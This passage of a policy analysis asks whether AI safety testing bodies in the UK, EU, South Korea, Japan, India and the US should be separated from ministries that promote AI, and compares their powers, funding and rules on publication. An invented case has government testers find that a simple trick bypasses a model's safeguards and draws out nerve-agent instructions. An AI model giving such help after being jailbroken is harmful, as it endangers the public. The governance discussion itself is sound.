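UK AISI has continued to publish results that governments might prefer to play down. Its December 2025 report on advanced AI found that models beat researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helped beginners do laboratory work they previously couldn't do, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above that trend.

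Narayan (2026) cited the May figures in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, and acknowledged that UK AISI had itself reported one of the summer's incidents with AI agents. Admitting its own accident was a good sign of the institute's honesty, since the institute depends on companies trusting it with their unreleased models.

Ministers still describe the testing as a way to achieve growth. Narayan told Computer Weekly that the December report would help the country "unlock its benefits for growth" while keeping safety "front and centre". This goal is compatible with honest tests, but it would become a problem if ministers began to judge the testers by how much confidence in AI they created.

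### Testing by invitation

In 2024 a committee of MPs found that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at a summit the previous November, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Access has since improved. Westminster Brief reports that in May 2026 a minister told Parliament that UK AISI had worked with all the leading companies before they released their models, including Anthropic on Mythos.

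But a company can still refuse to cooperate. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when UK AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal right to test models or power to stop a release.

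This dependence may put more pressure on UK AISI than the growth programme around it does. The testers know that a developer that disliked a report could give them less time with its next model.

The government has promised a law several times without giving UK AISI any powers. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill mainly concerns essential services such as hospitals and water companies. UK AISI could learn about more accidents through reporting rules, but it still could not test a model against a developer's wishes.

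On 30 November Burnham proposed four international principles for AI, including checks by independent experts. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluations. The government's position has changed little since 2023, as it still offers tests rather than requiring them. The November budget provided another £500 million for a package that includes testing advanced AI, but the package also pays for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so UK AISI's share could be much smaller.

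The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of "AI assurance", meaning services that check whether AI systems are safe. Promoting that industry would conflict with safety much less than promoting AI developers would, because demand for assurance grows when testing becomes stricter. But companies that sell tests to AI developers have their own reasons to please those developers.

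There is no documented case of British ministers changing a test or suppressing a result to help the AI industry. MPs have raised a related concern about another body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds AI research. In the September letter to Narayan, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said it was "a clear conflict of interest" for the agency's chairman, Matt Clifford, to take a senior role at Anthropic while keeping his public post. The government could resolve that conflict, if it is one, by making Clifford choose between the jobs, but the department would still have to both promote AI and test it.

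The more general criticism is that the pursuit of growth has shaped the government's whole approach. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that Britain had concentrated on AI's economic benefits, although it had taken important steps on national security. On this view, even before UK AISI tested anything, the aim of promoting AI had discouraged ministers from giving anyone the power to act on the results.

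### South Korea gives both jobs to its science ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, covers both promotion and safety oversight, whereas the EU put the promotional duty in a separate decision. The Korean act requires the minister of science and ICT to draw up a national AI plan every three years. It also provides for government support for research, training data, data centres, start-ups and companies expanding abroad.

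The same minister enforces the safety rules. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry. The act's implementing decree applies this duty to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming a systemic risk. Other rules cover AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

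The minister can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to stop or correct it. But the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a very small amount for a large company.

The ministry also decided not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to prepare. This favoured the industry, but it does not prove that the ministry put promotion ahead of safety. The EU also left a year between when its rules for general-purpose models took effect and when it could enforce them, and a regulator responsible only for safety might have done the same with a new law.

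A more direct conflict could arise from the ministry's programme to build national AI models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to receive state support in a contest to produce a Korean rival to the leading foreign models. If one of these companies broke the safety rules, the ministry would have to punish a company it had selected and helped. Neither MMS nor the EU AI Office was so closely tied to particular companies. There is no documented case of the ministry treating any of the chosen companies leniently.

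South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory that develops technology for Korean industry. The AI Basic Act authorizes the minister to run a safety institute, which gives the institute a firmer legal basis than its British counterpart. It does research and testing for the ministry but cannot punish anyone. South Korea belongs on the first rung because the minister is in charge of both promotion and enforcement.

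### Japan's promotion law

Japan passed its AI law on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Its official name is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technologies, and its provisions focus on promotion. The law set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, to write a national plan for developing and using AI.

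The act's oversight provisions are brief. The government must study cases in which misuse of AI has violated people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's AI policies, but the act sets no fines for those that don't. The government can still enforce other laws against companies, such as those on privacy and copyright.

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, before it passed the law. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry, and several other ministries help guide the institute's work. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to "red teaming", or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It has no power to demand a model from a developer or to stop a release.

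The arrangement, which the parent agency's name describes, belongs on the first rung. It partly resembles that of NISA, the nuclear regulator that was housed in the economy ministry until after Fukushima. Unlike the AI institute, however, NISA had the power to order a company to act and failed to use it. There appears to be no documented clash between the institute's safety work and the government's promotion of AI, but the institute makes no binding decisions and so has had few occasions for one.

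### India's institute inside the IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. The mission pays for computing power, data, skills and start-ups. "Safe and Trusted AI", one of its seven parts, received about 20 crore rupees, or 0.2% of the total, compared with about 44% for computing power.

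The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced on 30 January 2025, belongs to that small part of the mission. It works through a network of universities and other partners, mainly on research, tools and standards suited to India. It has no power over companies. The head of the mission oversees both the institute and the promotional programmes, so India is also on the first rung.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which runs the mission, has some powers of its own. For example, it makes the rules for online platforms, which since February 2026 have required labels on AI-generated material. In November 2025 the ministry published AI guidelines that recommended relying on existing laws for now. Under one of their principles, "innovation over restraint", responsible innovation should come before caution if all else is equal, and few governments have stated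 so openly which of the two jobs takes priority.

The ministry had already faced that choice. On 1 March 2024 it told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Founders and investors protested that this would cripple Indian start-ups, and a minister quickly said that start-ups were exempt. The cabinet then approved the IndiaAI Mission. On 15 March the ministry replaced its instruction with one that asked only for labels warning users that a model might be unreliable.

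This is the best-documented clash in any of the five places. The ministry imposed a safety measure, the industry objected that it would hurt growth, and the ministry gave way within two weeks. It may still have been right to withdraw the measure. The original instruction was vague, its legal force was doubtful, and the ministry had no staff ready to judge the models. A separate safety regulator might have withdrawn it for those reasons alone, but would probably have tried to replace it with a better test rather than a warning label.

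### The five arrangements compared

The rungs below refer to the ladder of structural separation, on which the fifth is the most independent.

| Body | Duty to promote AI | Power over companies | Rung | Clash between the two jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and support competitiveness | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can order a recall or impose a fine | 1 | None documented in a case against a company; the EU agreed to delay its high-risk rules |
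| UK AISI | None of its own, but its department runs AI strategy and adoption | None; it tests by agreement, publishes and advises | 2 | None documented |
| South Korea's science ministry and AI Safety Institute | National AI plan, industry support and a contest to build Korean models | The ministry can investigate, order corrections and fine up to 30 million won | 1 | None documented in a case against a company; the ministry suspended fines for at least a year |
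| Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters and AI Safety Institute | National plan to develop and use AI | Guidance and advice, with no penalties under the AI law | 1 | None documented |
| India's technology ministry and IndiaAI Safety Institute | The IndiaAI Mission | The ministry regulates online platforms; the institute has no powers | 1 | The ministry dropped its permission requirement in March 2024 after protests from the industry |

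## Would separating the two jobs make AI oversight stronger?

Separation would probably make oversight stronger, but not by much at first. It makes it harder for officials to tone down or withhold a bad test result. Most of today's AI testing bodies would gain more from a right to demand models for testing and a legal duty to publish what they find. Separation would matter more once a body could stop a release, because companies and ministers would then have more reason to try to influence its decisions.

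### How well does the comparison with offshore drilling hold?

Governments want what both industries produce, and the companies have most of the expertise. Severe failures are also rare in both, so an official who neglects safety will usually have left the job before one happens. The multitask model predicts that officials in these conditions will shift their effort towards work with visible results.

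But most AI bodies, unlike MMS, collect no revenue from the industry and issue no permits. MMS staff could have refused BP's applications, whereas a tester that needs a company's consent may never see the model. The EU AI Office is the closest match to MMS because it can demand access.

The motive for promoting AI is also different. Lease revenue mattered far more to the Interior Department than to most other departments. Beating other countries at AI matters to the whole cabinet, so moving the testers to another ministry does less to shield them from pressure to promote it. But national rivalry can also make a government stricter, because a government that treats a model as a strategic asset will worry about who else can use it.

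AI is also harder to inspect than offshore equipment, where inspectors knew what a working valve looked like. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change quickly, so what needs testing before release keeps changing, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in drugs or aircraft.

The lesson about senior managers applies despite these differences. The conflict at MMS was most plausible among the people who ran both leasing and safety, and the EU AI Office and several Asian ministries also put the same people in charge of promotion and safety. The lesson about reversibility applies too, because CAISSI, like the split offshore bureaus, exists by a minister's decision and could be undone the same way. Nobody could isolate the effect of the offshore split, so the offshore record gives no firm reason to expect fewer accidents after a split.

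Researchers often look to regulators in other industries for models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that they study the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints and that this part of the literature is quite optimistic. Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX are reasons for less optimism.

### A hypothetical case: one week before release

The following case is invented. A company plans to release a new model in a week. Ministers have praised it as proof that the country can keep up with its rivals, and the head of government will speak at the launch. Government testers with an early copy now find that a simple trick gets around the model's safeguards. It then gives a beginner instructions for most of the steps in making a nerve agent. Fixing this would take three weeks. Nobody has tried the instructions in a laboratory, so a reasonable person could doubt how dangerous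 they are.

Suppose the testers work in a unit of the ministry for economic growth, and their head reports to an official who also runs the ministry's AI industry programme. That official could delay the findings without hiding anything, by asking for another round of tests. The request would be sensible, but if the tests take eight days, the model will be released before they finish. The official could also rewrite the summary, so that the minister reads that the model "may offer some help in limited settings". The ministry's press office decides what the public hears. Only the minister can act, by asking the company to wait. The advantage of this arrangement is speed, because a worried minister could settle the matter with one telephone call on Monday night.

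If the testers worked in a separate bureau under the same minister, the industry officials could no longer edit the report, though they could send the minister a memo disputing it. The minister would have to choose between the two documents and could not later claim ignorance. But the minister would still control publication, choose the bureau's head and propose its budget. A head who wanted to keep the job might soften the report without being asked.

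The commissioners of an independent statutory body can publish a warning on their own authority, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and no minister can edit it. But they may need a vote and legal advice first, which could be hard to complete within a week. They may also soften the wording if they depend on the company for access to its next model. They can halt the release only if the law gives them that power. Otherwise, the company can go ahead on Monday despite the published warning.

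| | Unit in a growth ministry | Separate bureau, same minister | Independent statutory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can delay the finding? | Any superior, by asking for more tests | The bureau's head or the minister | The commissioners, or a court if the company sues |
| Who can soften it? | Officials who also promote the industry | The bureau's head, perhaps in anticipation | The commissioners, perhaps to keep access |
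| Who can publish it? | The ministry | The minister | The commissioners |
| Who can act on it? | The minister, by persuasion unless a law gives more power | The same | The commissioners, if the law allows it |

Separating the two jobs changes who can soften or publish a finding far more than it changes who can stop the model. The case for separation also assumes that the testers have a copy of the model. A company that supplies models voluntarily might be less willing to give one to a body that could embarrass it a week before launch.

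The closest real case is the Commerce Department's use of export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows that a growth ministry can act, but not necessarily well. The models had already been out for three days when the order came, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States, and Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all users. The EU had gained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A law written for the purpose might have let officials require a fix before launch.

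### Where should the overseer sit?

Few of the American proposals insist on moving AI oversight out of the department that promotes business. The clearest exception is *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which the advocacy group ControlAI wrote when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The paper proposes making the institute an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department, but says in a footnote that the move has "a wide range of costs and benefits" and that Congress might reasonably leave the institute where it is.

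Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, because Commerce's mission of economic growth could clash with safety, Transformer reports. But the Energy Department is also a partner of AI companies, through a supercomputing agreement. ControlAI advises against the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June calls for studying a smaller move, out of NIST but still within Commerce.

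In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended that the country's planned AI Office be a standalone agency with its own budget rather than a unit of the enterprise department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026).

Other proposals would divide the oversight work itself. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that one set of organisations define what "safe" means, another build the testing equipment and a third run the tests, mainly because they worry about company influence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Trump's June order the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. Liu would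 have federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres take no money from developers and their contracts restrict outside work. Either change could improve the tests, but the promotional duty would remain in place.

### Appointment and dismissal

ControlAI proposes a panel of commissioners with staggered terms. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. That was the standard American design for an independent agency until 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can dismiss such commissioners at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). On the same day, the court voted 5–4 to keep Federal Reserve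 governors' protection from at-will dismissal.

An American AI regulator is therefore unlikely to reach the fifth rung in its old form. Congress can still require Senate confirmation and forbid a cabinet secretary to reorganise the body. In the hypothetical case, a president could dismiss the commissioners, but probably not before Monday without attracting attention. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want private auditors, accredited by a federal clearinghouse, to do more of the checking because the ruling weakens independent agencies. That avoids relying on commissioners' job security, but the president would presumably still have influence over whoever runs the clearinghouse.

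### Funding

A tester can get its money from the legislature, which may give too little, or from the industry, which may want something in return. Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. They would let AI companies pay for shared test equipment but not for writing the standards. Nonprofit testers face this problem too. METR, one of the best known, receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

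Several proposals would take industry money without letting a company choose its tester. Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse would collect fees and assign the auditors itself, but the scheme is opt-in, so a dissatisfied company could presumably leave. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would route the fees for private examiners through a government-run fund and limit how much of an examiner's income could come from one developer. Iskandar Haykel, Bradford Kimball and Morgan Plummer describe the plan in the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a safeguard that could be a useful addition, although it was designed for a body that would judge who controls AI companies. That body would have two years of funding in hand before it published its first judgement, so nobody could immediately punish it for an unwelcome one.

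Even arm's-length money can come with conditions, as the House bill on offshore inspection fees showed.

### Control of publication

In the hypothetical case, a legal duty to publish would have achieved much of what separating the two jobs would. If the law had required the testers to issue a short public rating before release, the growth ministry could still have argued about the wording but could not have kept the test secret.

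Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the levels fixed from the start, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has defined the limits. This system would answer the security argument behind the American pause on reports, and the public would still learn that a model had done badly.

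A body's credibility also depends on publishing its early mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues want it to state that its first evaluations carry only provisional confidence, which is sensible because the science is unsettled. A growth ministry might find that admission awkward if it wanted to advertise the country's models as safe.

### Access and the power to stop a release

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require companies to submit their most capable models to the testing centre before release, once the centre had enough staff. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model, and the company would have to disclose the findings and its response. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

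Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises that last rule because the requirement would be weakest when the centre was busiest. The rule would also make it matter more where in government the centre sits. If it were in the growth ministry, the official who asked for another round of tests could do more than delay a warning, because the company would gain legal permission to proceed once the deadline passed. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which would remove most of the temptation to delay.

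ARI would let the government halt a dangerous model at once. The halt would end after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If an official signed an order on Wednesday in the hypothetical case, the government would have until Saturday to go to court, and the model could stay off the market during a quick court review. These limits address the fear of arbitrary power well. But only senior officials in named offices could sign an order, and ARI leaves open whether the Commerce Department would hold all these powers. If the commerce secretary had to sign, the minister for growth would again be making the safety decision.

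| Proposal | Who would oversee AI | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | An independent agency outside Commerce | Could refuse a licence or shut a model down |
| ARI | Commerce, or several agencies | Could halt a model, with court review |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The existing centre, reporting to a cabinet-level official | Could test and recommend |
| Garcia and Siegel Singh | Private auditors under a federal clearinghouse | Would audit companies that opt in |

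Anthropic wants more power for the government than OpenAI does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases, with safeguards against misuse of that power. Google prefers an industry-backed standards body under federal supervision, with voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in July that companies submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

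That month the White House considered something similar, a plan for an AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission, modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers (Claims Journal, 2026). The plan would have taken oversight away from Commerce but given the industry a role in it. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed continuous testing by the government and outside groups, with NIST still writing the standards. She left the penalties for later negotiation, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

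### Staff who move to industry

Separating the two jobs would not remove conflicts of interest. Khan considers a revolving door between testers and companies close to unavoidable, because hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies knows how to test their models. He faults OpenAI's blueprint for proposing to recruit people with this expertise without mentioning safeguards. The usual safeguards are recusing testers from cases that involve a former employer and requiring them to wait before taking a job with a company they have examined.

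New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit that applies to most government employees, and senior researchers at least five times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. A two-year ban on industry work could therefore cost a good researcher a lot of money, and many would never join the government. ARI would restrict moves into industry and also rotate examiners between companies. Nguyen and colleagues would pay for students' education in return for government service and try to make testing a career in itself. Rotation seems the cheapest of these options, but there are so few leading developers that an examiner would soon return to the same company.

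### A separate accident investigator

A regulator that investigates an accident may have to find itself at fault. Aviation avoids this by having a separate body investigate, so the National Transportation Safety Board was able to blame the FAA for its part in the ValuJet crash. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without such separation, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. It draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to copy aviation by creating independent investigators and keeping incident reports separate from questions of liability.

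An investigator would suit AI well. It would need far fewer people than a second testing body, and it would have little reason to protect either the industry or the testers. It could also examine whether the promotional duty had influenced a decision, which outsiders cannot determine about CAISI today. Yet the American plans mostly neglect the idea. ARI would require companies to report incidents, but the regulator's own examiners, or private examiners working under it, would investigate them.

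An investigator starts work after the damage is done, so it would not help in the week before a release. It would also need the right to see a company's records.

### The case against separation

*There are too few experts.* If a government splits a small team, it may end up with two weak ones. This is a serious objection to building a second testing body, but a government can also leave the testers where they are and move the promotional work. For example, another office of the Commerce Department could oppose foreign AI rules without taking any testers from CAISI. Khan counts roughly five leading developers in the United States and thinks a government team could assess them directly, without waiting for a private auditing industry to grow.

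*Companies may stop cooperating.* A developer that now shares an unreleased model with a friendly centre might refuse a stricter one. This risk exists wherever testing is voluntary. If a government separated the jobs without adding a power to compel access, it could learn less than before. OpenAI and Anthropic say they would accept compulsory testing, although OpenAI's version would leave the final decision with the company.

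*The same research serves both jobs.* The proposal for a national AI laboratory would combine them. A single laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department would test models for security risks, develop standards and support exports, on the grounds that all three depend on understanding how models behave. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) also argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. Both are right about the long run, but the two jobs still conflict in the hypothetical case, where customers are waiting and the launch is on Monday. Two bodies with separate leadership could also share a laboratory.

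The International Atomic Energy Agency may be a counter-example to the case for separation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that most assessments credit the agency with success in both promoting nuclear energy and monitoring countries' compliance with the rules. But its monitors mainly check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A country that wants reactors usually also wants its neighbours inspected, so the two jobs support each other more than leasing and rig safety did.

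*A regulator with only one purpose may be too cautious.* The public will blame it for a disaster but not for a useful product that never appeared. The NRC's critics have said this for decades. The problem matters little for bodies such as UK AISI, which cannot stop anything, but much more for the regulator ControlAI proposes, which would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Lawmakers can limit excessive caution without giving the regulator a duty to promote the industry. They can set deadlines, let companies appeal to a court and require the regulator to consider the benefits it would be delaying. They can also make the whole scheme temporary, as in ARI's proposal, which would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

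The hardest objection to answer, particularly since the *Slaughter* ruling, is that politicians will interfere however agencies are organised. Separation cannot stop a president from dismissing commissioners or a legislature from cutting their budget. But it can make them do so openly, which may deter some of them.

The interference won't always favour the industry. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly delaying releases based on criteria it had not specified, and the White House's July plan followed complaints from Silicon Valley about the same practice. A company that fears an unpredictable minister has its own reason to want an independent regulator. It may also want that regulator to be lenient, but it would have to argue for leniency in public, against a law with written criteria.
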